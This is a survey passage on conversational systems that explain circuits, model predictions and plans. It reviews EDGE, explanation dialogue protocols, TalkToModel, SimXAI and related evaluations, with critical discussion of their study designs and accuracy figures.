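Cawsey collected transcripts of people explaining electronic circuits, some in conversation with a listener and some without. According to Carberry's review of Cawsey's book *Explanation and Interaction*, the two sets were markedly similar in content. If talking to the listener hardly changes what an explainer covers, a program can choose its content much as earlier text generators did and use separate rules to run the conversation, as EDGE does. Its *content planning* determines what to cover and in what order, and its *dialogue planning* determines how to open a topic, when to check the user's knowledge and how to handle an interruption.

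Gilbert reproduces Cawsey's scheme for the content, which breaks large explanatory tasks into smaller ones:

- To explain a circuit, describe it, explain its behaviour and summarise. A shorter alternative is to give only its type and a summary.
- To describe a circuit, give its type, its function and its components, or compare it with something else.
- To describe a component, give its function and how its output depends on its input.

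EDGE chooses between alternatives by checking their constraints. A comparison, for instance, makes sense only if the user understands the thing being compared to. Rules can also have prerequisites, which are pieces of background knowledge that EDGE teaches only to users who lack them.

EDGE's dialogue rules draw on a study of classroom talk by John Sinclair and Malcolm Coulthard, who divided lessons into four levels: transactions, exchanges, moves and acts. A transaction is a stretch of talk on one topic, which EDGE can open by announcing that it will explain how a certain circuit works. Transactions consist of exchanges, such as a question with its answer, and exchanges consist of moves, where EDGE adds markers like "Right" and "OK". Acts are the smallest units. Cawsey had to extend this model because the explainers in her transcripts asked whether the listener knew a concept before deciding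 how to explain it, which PEA could not do.

About a decade later, in *Supporting Constructive Learning with a Feedback Planner*, Core, Moore and Zinn compared EDGE with three newer tutoring programs and found that only EDGE had begun to separate teaching from the management of conversation. One of the newer programs, a tutor on the circulatory system, corrected students using templates that combined "No", "actually" and the medical content, so making the corrections gentler would have required editing its teaching rules. EDGE's content rules could also be reused for other devices, because they refer in general terms to a device's function or structure and get the particulars from a separate store of knowledge.

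### One explanation, step by step

EDGE's light detector consists of a fixed resistor and a light-dependent resistor, whose resistance changes with the light. Together they form a potential divider, a circuit that splits a voltage in proportion to two resistances. The output voltage therefore depends on the light.

Users state their level of expertise before the explanation starts, and EDGE uses the stereotype for that level to fill in an overlay user model. The model separates concepts the user knows from those the user might know. These categories are coarser than the probabilities that some later systems calculate.

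EDGE starts with only an outline of its plan, which is to describe the circuit, explain its behaviour and summarise. Core and colleagues explain that before each turn, EDGE expands the unfinished part of the plan only until it finds something it can print. Leaving the rest for later lets it consult the latest user model at every step.

Cawsey and Raudaskoski, in *Repair Work in Human-Computer Dialogue*, pick up the explanation just after EDGE has named the two components and before it has described how each behaves. EDGE pauses, and the user asks what a light-dependent resistor is. The user types the question as a short command in this version, but would pick it from a menu in the version Cawsey describes in her book. EDGE replies that it is a resistor whose resistance depends on the intensity of the light.

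EDGE can update its user model in two ways after a response like this. It can revise the entry for the concept itself, and it can adjust the user's presumed level of expertise, which changes its assumptions about concepts that nobody has mentioned yet. The second method lets EDGE infer a lot from one response, but a wrong inference can then affect several concepts. If an experienced engineer happened not to know one component, EDGE might explain several others that the engineer already knew.

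The question also changes the rest of the plan. The light-dependent resistor is now the current topic, so EDGE describes its behaviour first. It continues, "Anyway, when its input light intensity is high", and adds that the resistance is then quite low. If the user had asked about the fixed resistor, the same method should have led EDGE to describe that resistor first.

"Anyway" signals that the side question is over and the main explanation has resumed. The user can understand "its" because the light-dependent resistor was the last thing discussed. To use either word correctly, EDGE must keep track of where the explanation stood before the interruption and what the current focus is. Gilbert points out that a stored plan provides both.

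### Answering now or later

EDGE normally answers a question at once and then tries to return to what it was explaining. This is the obvious policy for a question like the one above, because a user who doesn't know what the component is will learn little from a description of its behaviour.

The choice is harder when the user asks about something the explainer was about to cover anyway. Suppose the user, on hearing the names of the components, had asked how the circuit's output voltage depends on the light. The explanation of the circuit's behaviour would have answered this, but only after the user had learned how each component behaves, so an immediate answer would rely on facts the user hasn't heard yet. The explainer can instead defer the question by telling the user that the answer is coming, and then carry on.

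Core and colleagues studied records of human tutors teaching students basic electricity by chat. The tutors did not always respond immediately to side questions or small errors, and sometimes dealt with more serious errors first. Core and colleagues say a tutor can deal with such a matter immediately, deal with it later, or dismiss it as irrelevant. A tutor who always responded immediately could end up with a rambling lesson, run out of time and frustrate the student with constant minor corrections.

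A plan like EDGE's contains much of what a program needs to defer a question, since the program can check whether the topic is among the goals it has not reached. It would also have to make sure that it didn't later drop that goal as unnecessary. In Cawsey and Raudaskoski's example, though, EDGE answers a question about a topic that was still to come and brings the rest of that topic forward. This spares the user the wait and is probably the better choice whenever the topic can be explained on its own.

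### When the user is lost or mistaken

EDGE also accepts "Huh?". Like PEA, it looks for the cause of the confusion among its recorded assumptions, but it asks about the suspect concept before explaining it. In one of Cawsey and Raudaskoski's dialogues, it asks whether the user knows what sort of circuit a light detector is. The user answers "No", and EDGE explains that it is a kind of potential divider, then resumes with "Anyway". The check adds a turn, but if the user had said "Yes", EDGE would have avoided a needless definition and could have looked for the problem elsewhere.

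Unlike PEA, EDGE can also discover problems that the user hasn't noticed, because it asks questions about the circuit. In another dialogue it asks for the output voltage of the light detector, and the user replies "High". EDGE says no, compares the circuit with a heat detector, and points out that the light detector's output depends on light instead of heat. Then it asks the question again.

This is a simple form of monitoring. The repair that follows is less convincing because it helps only if the user already understands heat detectors. It also contains the answer to the question that EDGE then repeats, so a correct second reply would show little more than that the user had read the previous sentence.

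Sometimes EDGE can't interpret the user's question. Its responses then follow the work of Pirkko Raudaskoski, a linguist who had studied how people and computers repair such failures. If the user asks about a "light-circuit", which EDGE doesn't recognise, it replies "What-is-a what?", and the user only has to supply the correct name. If it recognises the circuit but not the type of question, it asks "What about the light-detector-circuit?" After repeated errors, it lists the questions and objects it recognises. These replies show the user which part of the question to fix, which a general error message would not.

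### Planning the whole explanation or planning as you go

When Moore and Paris published their requirements in 1991, researchers disagreed about how much of an explanation a program should plan before the user sees any of it. Suthers and Lester and Porter wanted the program to plan the whole explanation and then revise the plan with "critics", routines that look for faults. Cawsey and Moore favoured breaking down one goal at a time, so that the program could start producing text before the plan was complete.

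According to Moore and Paris, a program that completes its plan before it starts explaining can optimise the explanation, but it spends considerable effort on planning and revision before it gets any feedback. Planning piece by piece lets the program change course as soon as the user responds.

Suppose a lesson covers the light detector and then the heat detector, both of which are potential dividers. A program that plans the whole lesson in advance can explain potential dividers once, at the beginning. A program that plans as it goes hasn't yet looked ahead to the second circuit, so it may explain them halfway through the light detector, where the explanation fits less well. But if the user turns out to understand potential dividers already, the program that plans as it goes can skip a step, while the one that planned the whole lesson has to rework its opening and everything that refers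 back to it.

Core and colleagues point out that a program that skips steps must make sure the remaining parts still form a coherent conversation. The human tutor in their records might ask for definitions of an electrical source and load early in a session but generally left them out later. Plan critics could check a finished plan for coherence, but a program that plans one turn at a time has no finished plan to check.

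For tutoring, Zinn, Moore and Core (2005), in *Intelligent Information Presentation for Tutoring Systems*, favor planning as you go. They see no need for an elaborate plan in advance, because a student can do many things at any point and a tutor can predict few of them. They would still begin with a sketchy high-level plan, following the example of robotics, where machines that only reacted to their surroundings were robust but could not be extended to more meaningful tasks without memory and goals.

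EDGE had already adopted this compromise. It plans an outline first and generates the sentences later, so it can digress and then return to the outline. The disagreement, then, is about how detailed the plan should be before the first sentence, and the best level of detail probably depends on how often users interrupt. Moore and Paris called for experiments on the trade-off.

### Eight users and four circuits

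Cawsey had eight people use EDGE to obtain explanations of four circuits. Carberry reports that Cawsey recorded the sessions and that the users filled in a questionnaire at the end of each one about the system's performance and acceptability. Carberry notes that the main aim was to find improvements rather than to test whether the underlying approach was sound. The users found many faults. Cawsey corrected some, but others would have required substantial changes to how EDGE generates explanations.

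Her thesis concludes cautiously that the approach has practical potential, and Cawsey and Raudaskoski write that it "proved useful" in an evaluation of an early version. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences can contribute to the field, calls the evaluation anecdotal and notes that it had no comparison. This criticism is fair, because a questionnaire about the system cannot establish *objective understanding*, which researchers measure with test questions or tasks. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the users would have been just as satisfied with the same material on a single page.

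EDGE was unusually well suited to such a comparison because its content rules are separate from its dialogue rules. Cawsey could have given one group the full dialogue and another group much the same content without pauses or questions. The comparison would have needed more than eight people, though, because only a very large difference would show up between two groups of four.

The evaluation also left open how people would have behaved without menus. Because the menus showed users what they could ask, there is little evidence of whether they could have put their confusion into words, or whether a program could have understood them. Core and colleagues also object to menus in teaching because students only have to recognise the right answer instead of constructing it, and they cite research showing that students learn best by constructing knowledge themselves. Menus also make it harder for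 EDGE to monitor what a student understands. A student who guesses among four answers will be right a quarter of the time, and EDGE may then leave out something the student needed.

Users could interrupt only where EDGE paused, so the sessions could not show whether people got lost at those points or at others. A menu also could not detect a user's mumbling or hesitation.

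## Rules for explanation dialogues drawn from recorded human conversations

Cawsey took EDGE's dialogue rules from a study of classroom talk and extended them to fit her own transcripts. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues wanted a *protocol* for explanations in general, which is a set of rules for the moves each side may make at each point in a dialogue, whatever its topic. Other researchers had already written such protocols from theory. Madumal and colleagues objected that these were idealised and mostly untested against real conversations, so they started from recorded conversations instead.

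### Courtrooms, interviews and chatbots

The 398 explanation dialogues came from 20 transcripts. Of these dialogues, 145 came from Supreme Court hearings, 118 from interviews by journalists, and 50 from public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The other 85 came from chats between a person and a chatbot. The chatbot was the explainer in 68 of them and the person in 17.

The team labelled the transcripts by hand, piece by piece, with 17 codes such as "why question", "explanation" and "counter-argument". They followed grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from labelled data instead of testing an existing one. Then they counted how often each code occurred and looked at the order of the codes.

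In every kind of source, a dialogue typically contained several questions, explanations and acknowledgements. Except on Reddit, dialogues most often ended with an explanation, without a final "I see" from the person who had asked. This supports Moore and Paris's reluctance to read anything into a user's silence. If explanations normally end in silence, a user's silence is weak evidence of whether a particular one worked.

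People also disputed what they were told, though rarely on Reddit or with chatbots. Ordinary explainees probably argue less than the sources indicate, because judges question lawyers to test a case and journalists ask on behalf of an audience. Both may ask "Why?" without being confused.

### States and moves

Madumal and colleagues turned these patterns into a diagram of states, with the moves that lead from one to the next. In words, it comes to this:

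| Where the dialogue stands | What may happen next |
|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken | The explainee asks a question or puts forward an argument, or the explainer volunteers an explanation |
| The explainee has asked a question | The explainer explains, or asks what the question means |
| The explainer has explained | The explainee acknowledges the explanation, asks a follow-up question or disputes it, or the dialogue closes |
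| The explainee has acknowledged the explanation | The explainer acknowledges in return, the explainee asks a follow-up question, or the dialogue closes |
| The explainee has asked a follow-up question | The explainer explains further |
| The explainee has disputed something | The explainer concedes, offers a counter-argument or explains further |
| The explainer has conceded or countered | The argument ends, and the dialogue returns to the explanation or closes |

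Suppose a delivery company's program predicts that a parcel will be late. The customer asks why, and the program explains that snow has closed the regional depot. The customer acknowledges this with "OK", then asks a follow-up question about whether the parcel will come on Thursday. The program explains further that the depot should reopen on Thursday, so Friday is more likely. The customer disputes this because the depot's web page lists the depot as open. The program counters that the page is three days old, and the argument ends there. The customer then returns to the original question and asks whether the snow is the only reason for the delay. The program confirms that it is, the customer says "Thanks", and the dialogue ends.

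All of this counts as one dialogue because it stays on one topic. A question about a different parcel would start a second dialogue. The protocol has no move for resuming an abandoned topic, so a customer who then returned to the first parcel would start a third.

### Testing the protocol in a board game

To see whether people would keep to the protocol with a machine, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play an online version of Ticket to Ride, in which players compete to build railway routes between cities. A program predicted the opponent's plans from their moves and from eye-tracking data that showed which cities they looked at. A hidden researcher, posing as the program, put the predictions into words and sent them to the player in a chat window. Each prediction came with a reason, for example that the opponent kept looking at a certain route. Players could reply however they liked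 or ignore the messages, but the researcher had to follow the protocol.

The games produced 101 dialogues, and 96 of them fitted the rules. In the other five, people made moves in parallel. For instance, one player asked a follow-up question and started an argument before the answer arrived.

The result of 96 out of 101 is weaker support for the protocol than it seems. The researcher followed the protocol on purpose, so in practice only the players could break it. They had few ways to do so, because the protocol lets them acknowledge, ask, object or say nothing after an explanation. Madumal and colleagues did not check whether another protocol would have fitted equally well. They also did not test whether the players understood the predictions or whether the explanations helped them win.

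### When "Why?" is a challenge

The protocol treats explaining and arguing as separate activities, and a system has to identify which one it is engaged in. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) distinguishes them by purpose. An argument is meant to convince someone of a claim that is in doubt, while an explanation is meant to help someone understand a claim that both sides already accept. "The Challenger spacecraft exploded because an O-ring failed" is an explanation, because nobody doubts that it exploded.

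The difference affects what counts as a good answer. Bex and Walton give the example of a diabetic who gains weight and therefore produces more insulin, which makes the person eat more and gain more weight. This would be worthless as a proof that the person is gaining weight, since it assumes its conclusion, but it is fine as an explanation because the process really is circular.

But the wording of a question often doesn't show which kind of answer the speaker wants. In one of their examples, Allen argues that a city should protect its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable, and Beth asks why they are so valuable. She may doubt that they are, or she may agree and want to know more. Questions about predictions have the same ambiguity. A loan applicant who asks "Why?" accepts that the model predicted a default, but may well not accept that a default is likely.

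Bex and Walton's remedy is to ask the questioner which they meant. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) instead describes a protocol with separate requests for medical experts discussing a case. They request an explanation when they accept a claim but don't see why it holds, a justification when they don't accept it, and a clarification when they don't know a term. This removes the ambiguity only for users who can tell which request fits their problem, which the student with the operator stack often couldn't do.

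Bex and Walton's protocol has 16 rules and ten kinds of move, five for arguing and five for explaining. People may argue only for claims the other side doesn't yet accept, and may ask for explanations only of claims both sides accept. An explainer may admit to having no explanation, a move that Madumal and colleagues' protocol lacks. After every explanation, the explainee must indicate whether they understood it.

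Two of the rules would be hard to apply in practice. One allows explainers to explain only what the other person cannot already explain, which requires the kind of detailed user model that Moore and Paris thought a system could not count on having. The other bars players from making exactly the same move twice, which, taken literally, means that no one could say "Huh?" a second time.

### Checking and recording what the explainee understood

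In Madumal and colleagues' protocol, the only sign of success is that the explainee acknowledges the explanation. In Walton's *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (2011), an explanation succeeds only if it transfers understanding, and the dialogue shifts into an examination to test whether it has. EDGE's question about the light detector's output voltage was a small examination of this kind. In Bex and Walton's version, the examination begins when the explainee is not satisfied, and it tests the explanation itself rather than the explainee's understanding.

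Madumal and colleagues found no separate examination stage in their transcripts and left it out. That fairly describes how people talk, but it is a poor reason for a system to skip the check, particularly because the transcripts don't show whether the explainees had understood. People may skip the examination because it is awkward or slow, and a tutoring program could have good reason to include it anyway.

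*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) gave Walton's system a mathematical form and added a record of statements the explainee has not yet understood. A statement enters the record when the explainee asks for an explanation of it and leaves when the explainee reports understanding it. The explanation counts as successful if the record is empty at the end.

In their example, the explainer explains why coal is black. The explainee doesn't understand one statement in the explanation and asks about it. This opens a smaller explanation inside the larger one, and such requests can nest to any depth. (One of the rules forbids people from replying to their own moves. Strictly applied, it would block these nested requests, because the explainee makes them in reply to their own complaint, but the example doesn't follow it.) After hearing the smaller explanation, the explainee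 understands the statement but says that the explanation as a whole still makes no sense. The explainer then goes back to the original question and tries another explanation, as PEA did after the second "Huh?" The explainer can't repeat the one that failed, because another rule requires two replies to the same move to differ.

The record also prevents circular explanations, because the explainer may not use a statement that is still in the record. This would rule out some explanations of the diabetic's weight gain that Bex and Walton would allow. Arioua and Croitoru prove that the dialogue must end if the explainer has a finite number of explanations and each of them is finite. It ends even in their worst case, where the explainee asks about every statement, gets an answer every time and understands nothing.

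They concede that an empty record doesn't prove understanding, and two of their rules make it an even less reliable sign. An explainee who has reported understanding an explanation can't take that back, even after realising that they were wrong. And if the explainee challenges a statement and the explainer wins the resulting argument, the statement is removed from the record. The explainee may have been convinced but still be just as confused, a distinction that Bex and Walton drew.

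### Legal moves and bad explanations

A program that follows one of these protocols will not answer a question with a counter-argument or drop the explanation when an argument ends. With Arioua and Croitoru's rules, it will also avoid repeating a failed explanation and will eventually stop. These guarantees are useful and hold for any subject because the rules don't depend on what is being explained.

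For the same reason, the rules don't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The delivery program could have told the customer that the parcel was late because parcels are often late, and every later move would still have been legal. In a dialogue from the railway game, the program predicted that the opponent would build towards Houston, and the player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso. The program agreed, but the protocol would also have allowed it to argue back, wherever the opponent was really going.

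A protocol can specify that a program should explain more when the user says "Huh?", but the program needs something like the stored plans of PEA and EDGE to decide what to say.

### People explaining a model's predictions

Berman and Howes (2026), in *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems*, examined the content of such explanations more closely. At the University of Gothenburg, they had people rate ten music clips and used a statistical model to estimate each person's personality from the ratings. The model multiplied measures such as loudness and tempo by fixed weights, added up the results, and converted the total into the probability that the person was above the median on a trait such as openness.

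The participants then chatted in pairs. In each pair, the operator could see the respondent's results and charts of how much each musical preference had contributed to them. The respondent had to find out what the results were and where they came from. Seventy-four people took part, producing 35 dialogues, but only 13 of these included explanations of the predictions.

Berman rewrote the relevant passages as conversations between a person and a computer while developing a dialogue program that could produce the computer's side. Wherever the program fell short of the human operator, Berman either added a capability or left the gap for later research. Berman and Howes identified 11 capabilities that a system might need, such as giving several reasons at once, confirming a user's guess and saying that it has no answer.

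Another is correcting a question that rests on a mistake. One respondent, whose score for neuroticism was below the median, asked "Why am i neurotisk" and the operator replied, "no, minus 1.2". Madumal and colleagues' protocol doesn't allow this reply, since the explainer may answer a question only with an explanation or a request for clarification. Bex and Walton's rules allow only an explanation or an admission of having none. They would also forbid the question itself, because the two sides don't both accept that the respondent is neurotic. Berman and Howes cite a review of 15 conversational systems for explaining AI, none of which could detect and correct mistaken assumptions in users' questions.

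The operators sometimes made mistakes, so Berman and Howes departed from the recordings in places. When a respondent found it hard to see what in the music had led to an extraversion score of 0, the operator replied, "Yeah, so disagree?", mistaking confusion for an objection. The same operator suggested that the respondent's low neuroticism score came from not enjoying death metal, although the model had no information about death metal. The rewritten system treats confusion as a request for an explanation and gives only reasons that the model actually used.

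An acknowledgement can be weak evidence of understanding, as one operator's mistake shows. The operator told a respondent that their openness score was low because they did not prefer loud, high-energy music. The model had actually lowered the score because it classed the respondent as someone who liked loud music. The respondent doubted that any of the clips had been loud, but then said "ok, I see". All the protocols above would accept that reply as a sign of understanding.

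Thirteen dialogues about a low-stakes topic, many of them between people from a university, can show that these things happen but not how often. Berman and Howes also did not test whether users understand more when a system has the 11 capabilities.

### Explaining a judgement by arguing for it

Operators often explained a prediction the way people defend an opinion, by giving evidence for it, and they tended to leave out part of the argument. One said a conscientiousness score was based on a preference for non-live music and music with spoken words, and left the respondent to work out how the model links these preferences to conscientiousness. Another gave the general rule but not the facts about the person. Respondents usually seemed able to infer the missing part.

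In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a thesis that includes this study, Berman (2026) found the same habit among doctors explaining their own judgements. The 12 medical dialogues came from recorded consultations, a textbook and conversations between anaesthetists during operations. Patients and colleagues rarely asked for reasons, even though Berman had found some of the dialogues by searching for the word "why". Most doctors gave their reasons along with the judgement, without being asked. One proposed a new antidepressant and explained that the patient had taken the old one for over two months, at an increased dose, without effect.

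When someone did ask, the answer could lead to more questions. A doctor wanted to X-ray a patient's lungs and, when asked why, said that the patient's blood oxygen was a bit lower than expected. The patient asked how high it was, and then what a low level might mean. Arioua and Croitoru allow for nested requests like these. These requests arose because the doctor had skipped the step from low oxygen to a possible lung problem. Berman suggests that the doctor may have done so to avoid frightening the patient.

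An explanation that argues for a decision may give a good argument that was not the reason for the decision. Adding a sentence about teeth to the tetracycline rule carries the same risk. In Berman's example, a benefits office rejects a claim, saying the claimant could do other work, when the caseworker's real reason is a suspicion of fraud.

A true reason can still mislead by what it omits. "You prefer quiet music" suggests that a quieter taste always counts towards openness. That is correct for the Gothenburg model, because its weight for loudness is the same for everyone. A more complex model might count a quiet taste towards openness for one person and against it for another. The same sentence could then be true of one prediction but lead the user to infer a false general rule.

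Berman's solution uses simple models in which the implied rule is guaranteed to hold, and generates the arguments from the model's weights. In a workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found such explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks and other complex models, where feature importance is usually only an estimate.

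## TalkToModel: answering free questions about a model's predictions

People who use feature importance at work usually get it as a chart or a ranked list and have nobody to ask about it. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 such people: 14 doctors who used explanations to understand models that diagnose diseases, and 12 policy researchers who did the same for models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-four disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and one said it was "extremely frustrating to just look at one explanation."

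Just as many disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. All 26 had used LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating feature importance. Only 11 understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood how any other method worked.

The practitioners also described what they would want from an explanation dialogue:

- Users should not have to learn or write commands to get an explanation (24 of 26).
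- The system should describe how accurate its explanation is (24).
- It should remember the context and allow follow-up questions (23).
- It should respond in real time (21).
- It should decide for itself which explanation method to run (17).

Twenty-four of the practitioners brought up dialogue before the interviewers did, so leading questions don't explain their interest. But they were mostly imagining a system rather than describing one they had used, and their interest doesn't show that they would know what to ask.

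### From a typed question to a computed answer

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system built by largely the same team. TalkToModel answers typed questions about any model that sorts the rows of a table into classes. In the main example, each row holds eight measurements for one patient, such as age, glucose and body mass index (BMI). The model uses them to predict whether the patient has diabetes, and TalkToModel explains those predictions rather than the disease itself.

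A language model first *parses* the question, which means translating it into a formal query. The query can use only 24 fixed operations, including these:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| filter | Keeps only the rows that meet a condition |
| change | Raises, lowers or sets a value, for what-if questions |
| predict | Gives the model's predictions |
| topk | Lists the k most important features |
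| cfe | Finds counterfactual explanations |
| mistakes | Describes the cases that the model tends to get wrong |
| previous filter | Fetches the last filter from the conversation |
| previous operation | Fetches the last operation other than a filter |

Suppose a user asks, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" Slack and colleagues give the query for this question:

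`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`

TalkToModel selects the patients over 35, estimates how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions for them, and keeps the top three features. It then fills in a template to write its reply, as MYCIN did. The reply repeats the age condition so the user can see which patients it covers.

Now the user types, "What about only those with a BMI over 40?" This leaves out the age limit and doesn't repeat what the user wants to know. Using the operations above, the query would be:

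`previous filter and filter bmi greater than 40 and previous operation`

TalkToModel looks back through the conversation, finds "age greater than 35" and "topk 3", and runs the query as if the user had typed the whole question. If the user then asks what the model predicts for "them", TalkToModel keeps looking back until it has both the age and BMI conditions, because the last filter refers to an earlier one.

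A vaguer follow-up, such as "What about only the older ones?", is harder. A filter on age needs a number, and the parser can use only numbers that appear in the user's message. A person would ask "Older than what?", but none of the 24 operations lets the system ask for clarification.

The parser is a version of T5, a fairly small language model, that Slack and colleagues trained on pairs of questions and queries. They wrote 687 templates for these pairs, with blanks for things like feature names and values. TalkToModel fills in the blanks from the table it is working with, which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. As the parser writes a query, the system blocks any word that would break the grammar, so every query can run, though it may not be the one the user meant.

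### Choosing which explanation to trust

LIME and SHAP can rank the same features differently. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour near one prediction, and the result depends on how wide an area it considers. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. TalkToModel runs LIME with four different widths and SHAP once, then picks the explanation whose top-ranked features change the prediction most when disturbed, since disturbing the most important features should change the prediction a lot.

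To apply the test, TalkToModel adds small random amounts to the feature that an explanation ranks highest and measures the average change in the prediction. It repeats this with the top two features together, then the top three, and so on up to half of all the features, and adds up the averages:

faithfulness = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(K)

F(k) is the average change from disturbing the top k features, and K is half the number of features. In an invented example, a model has four features, so K is 2. Disturbing glucose alone changes the predicted probability by 0.10 on average, disturbing BMI alone by 0.04, and disturbing both by 0.12. An explanation that ranks glucose first and BMI second scores 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. The reverse ranking scores 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, so TalkToModel uses the first ranking.

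Slack and colleagues compared this procedure with always using one method, on three datasets and two measures of faithfulness. It did best in five of the six comparisons and about as well as the best version of LIME in the other. But both measures work by disturbing features, and the procedure selects explanations in nearly the same way, so the measures favour it. The best of five explanations may still be poor, which is why the practitioners wanted to know how accurate an explanation was. Slack and colleagues say TalkToModel warns users about inaccurate explanations, but their sample dialogue contains no such warning.

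### How often the parser was right

To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid online workers to reword each question eight times. Removing poor rewordings left between 146 and about 200 questions per dataset. A query counted as correct only if it matched the intended one exactly. The table gives the percentage correct for three methods. The first reuses the query of the most similar training question, the second prompts GPT-J, a larger language model, with a few examples, and the third uses the trained T5. The last column covers only questions whose combination of operations did not occur in the training data.

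| Dataset | Most similar question | GPT-J, best result | Trained T5 | Trained T5, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8.4 | 44.7 | 76.8 | 51.2 |
| Credit risk | 16.5 | 40.0 | 63.5 | 44.6 |
| Reoffending | 21.9 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

T5 was clearly the best choice in 2022, but it still got 23% to 37% of the questions wrong, and it failed on most of the new combinations in two of the three datasets.

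### The comparison with a dashboard

Slack and colleagues also compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular program that offers similar analyses through tabs and menus. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, 43 of whom had no experience of machine learning beyond reading about it, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each answered five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model with one system and five similar questions with the other, and could choose "Could not determine".

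With TalkToModel, the healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. For the professionals, the same calculation gives about 94% and 46%. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 73.3% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 53.8% of the professionals. One professional preferred to look at the data and draw their own conclusions.

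These large differences have little to do with dialogue. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features. With TalkToModel, they could type the question as written. None of the ten questions depended on an earlier answer, so the study hardly tested follow-ups. It also wasn't a demanding test of objective understanding, because participants could look up each answer as they went.

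Slack and colleagues counted only six messages, out of more than 1,000, on which the conversational side of TalkToModel failed. Most of these were requests to elaborate, such as "more description". PEA was designed for this kind of follow-up, but TalkToModel has no operation for explaining a result in a different way.

### Replacing the parser with a language model that calls tools

Larger language models soon made it unnecessary to train a parser for each dataset. In *CoXQL*, Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) gave seven models instructions and a few examples, and had them translate questions into queries using 31 operations. The best model produced exactly the right query for 93.8% of the questions, compared with 44.3% for finding the most similar stored question. It chose the main operation first, then the details, and a separate program checked the result against a template. The test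 left out questions that combine several explanation operations, so the score is not directly comparable with T5's.

Wang and colleagues kept a fixed list of operations, rather than letting the language models answer freely, so that the explanations would be faithful to the model being explained. A language model can easily write a plausible reason for a prediction without examining the model that made it.

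*Tool calling* keeps the fixed operations but gives the language model more control. The model receives descriptions of functions it can run, chooses one, fills in the details from the conversation, and puts the result into words. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes such an interface, which lets clinicians ask why a model gave a patient a certain risk of cardiovascular disease.

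*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces TalkToModel's parser and templates with tool calling, but keeps its prediction model and explanation methods. The language model can call 11 functions. If a question lacks a detail that a function needs, the language model looks for it in the conversation and prompts the user if it isn't there. For example, a user who asks about "only the older ones" could get the question "Older than what?"

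They also show that TalkToModel can mishandle context. A user asks, "What if the glucose was 50?", and TalkToModel replies that the patient is still unlikely to have diabetes. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets the BMI to 105 and predicts diabetes. Its templated reply restates both values, so an attentive user can spot the mistake. SimXAI correctly takes "it" to mean glucose and predicts no diabetes.

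Two related systems had similar trouble. InterroLang (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts TalkToModel to models that process text. When a user asked it how to change an input to get a different prediction, it replied that this was probably outside its expertise. XAgent told a user that they would not get a loan and then could not interpret the question "Why?"

Nguyen and colleagues had 30 lay people use both the original TalkToModel and the SimXAI version to answer questions about the diabetes data and model. They designed some of the questions to require several turns. Participants got 92.1% right with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original, excluding questions they marked as unanswerable. SimXAI needed 1.32 turns per correct answer, compared with 2.70 for the original, and 80% of the participants preferred it. The original had done much better in Slack and colleagues' study, probably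 largely because those questions were self-contained.

The improvement lowers fidelity, because templates can only report what a function returned, while a language model may add something or get it wrong. On 71 test questions in two subject areas, Nguyen and colleagues judged SimXAI's replies faithful to the function's output 93.6% and 91.5% of the time. They used a small language model, and a larger one might make fewer mistakes. The figures don't measure whether the function's output was right about the prediction model.

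SimXAI's language model can also skip the function call and answer a question from what it learned in training. That is fine for "What is BMI?" but not for a question about the reasons behind a prediction.

### Explaining a plan, and suggesting what to ask

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with planning software to explain why a plan cannot meet all of a user's goals. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but does not have time for both dinner and the match. The software calculates *conflicts*, which are the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be met, and *corrections*, which are the smallest sets of goals that the user could drop to make the rest possible. Because a conflict is a fact about what the family has time to do, an explanation of it is correct as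 long as the calculation is right and the wording preserves the result.

The language model plays several roles, each with its own instructions. Suppose the current plan includes the match and the user asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" As question translator, the language model turns this into a formal "how" question about the dinner goal. The planning software finds that the match would have to be dropped, and the explanation translator replies, "You'd need to cancel the sports match." The explanation translator always receives both the conflicts and the corrections, so it can often answer a follow-up without another calculation.

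The question translator has to determine whether a question needs a new calculation. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of its translations and found 91 correct. Most of the errors were unnecessary requests for clarification or questions passed on as follow-ups when they needed a new calculation. The second kind of error is more dangerous because the user may get a confident answer that isn't based on the calculation it needs.

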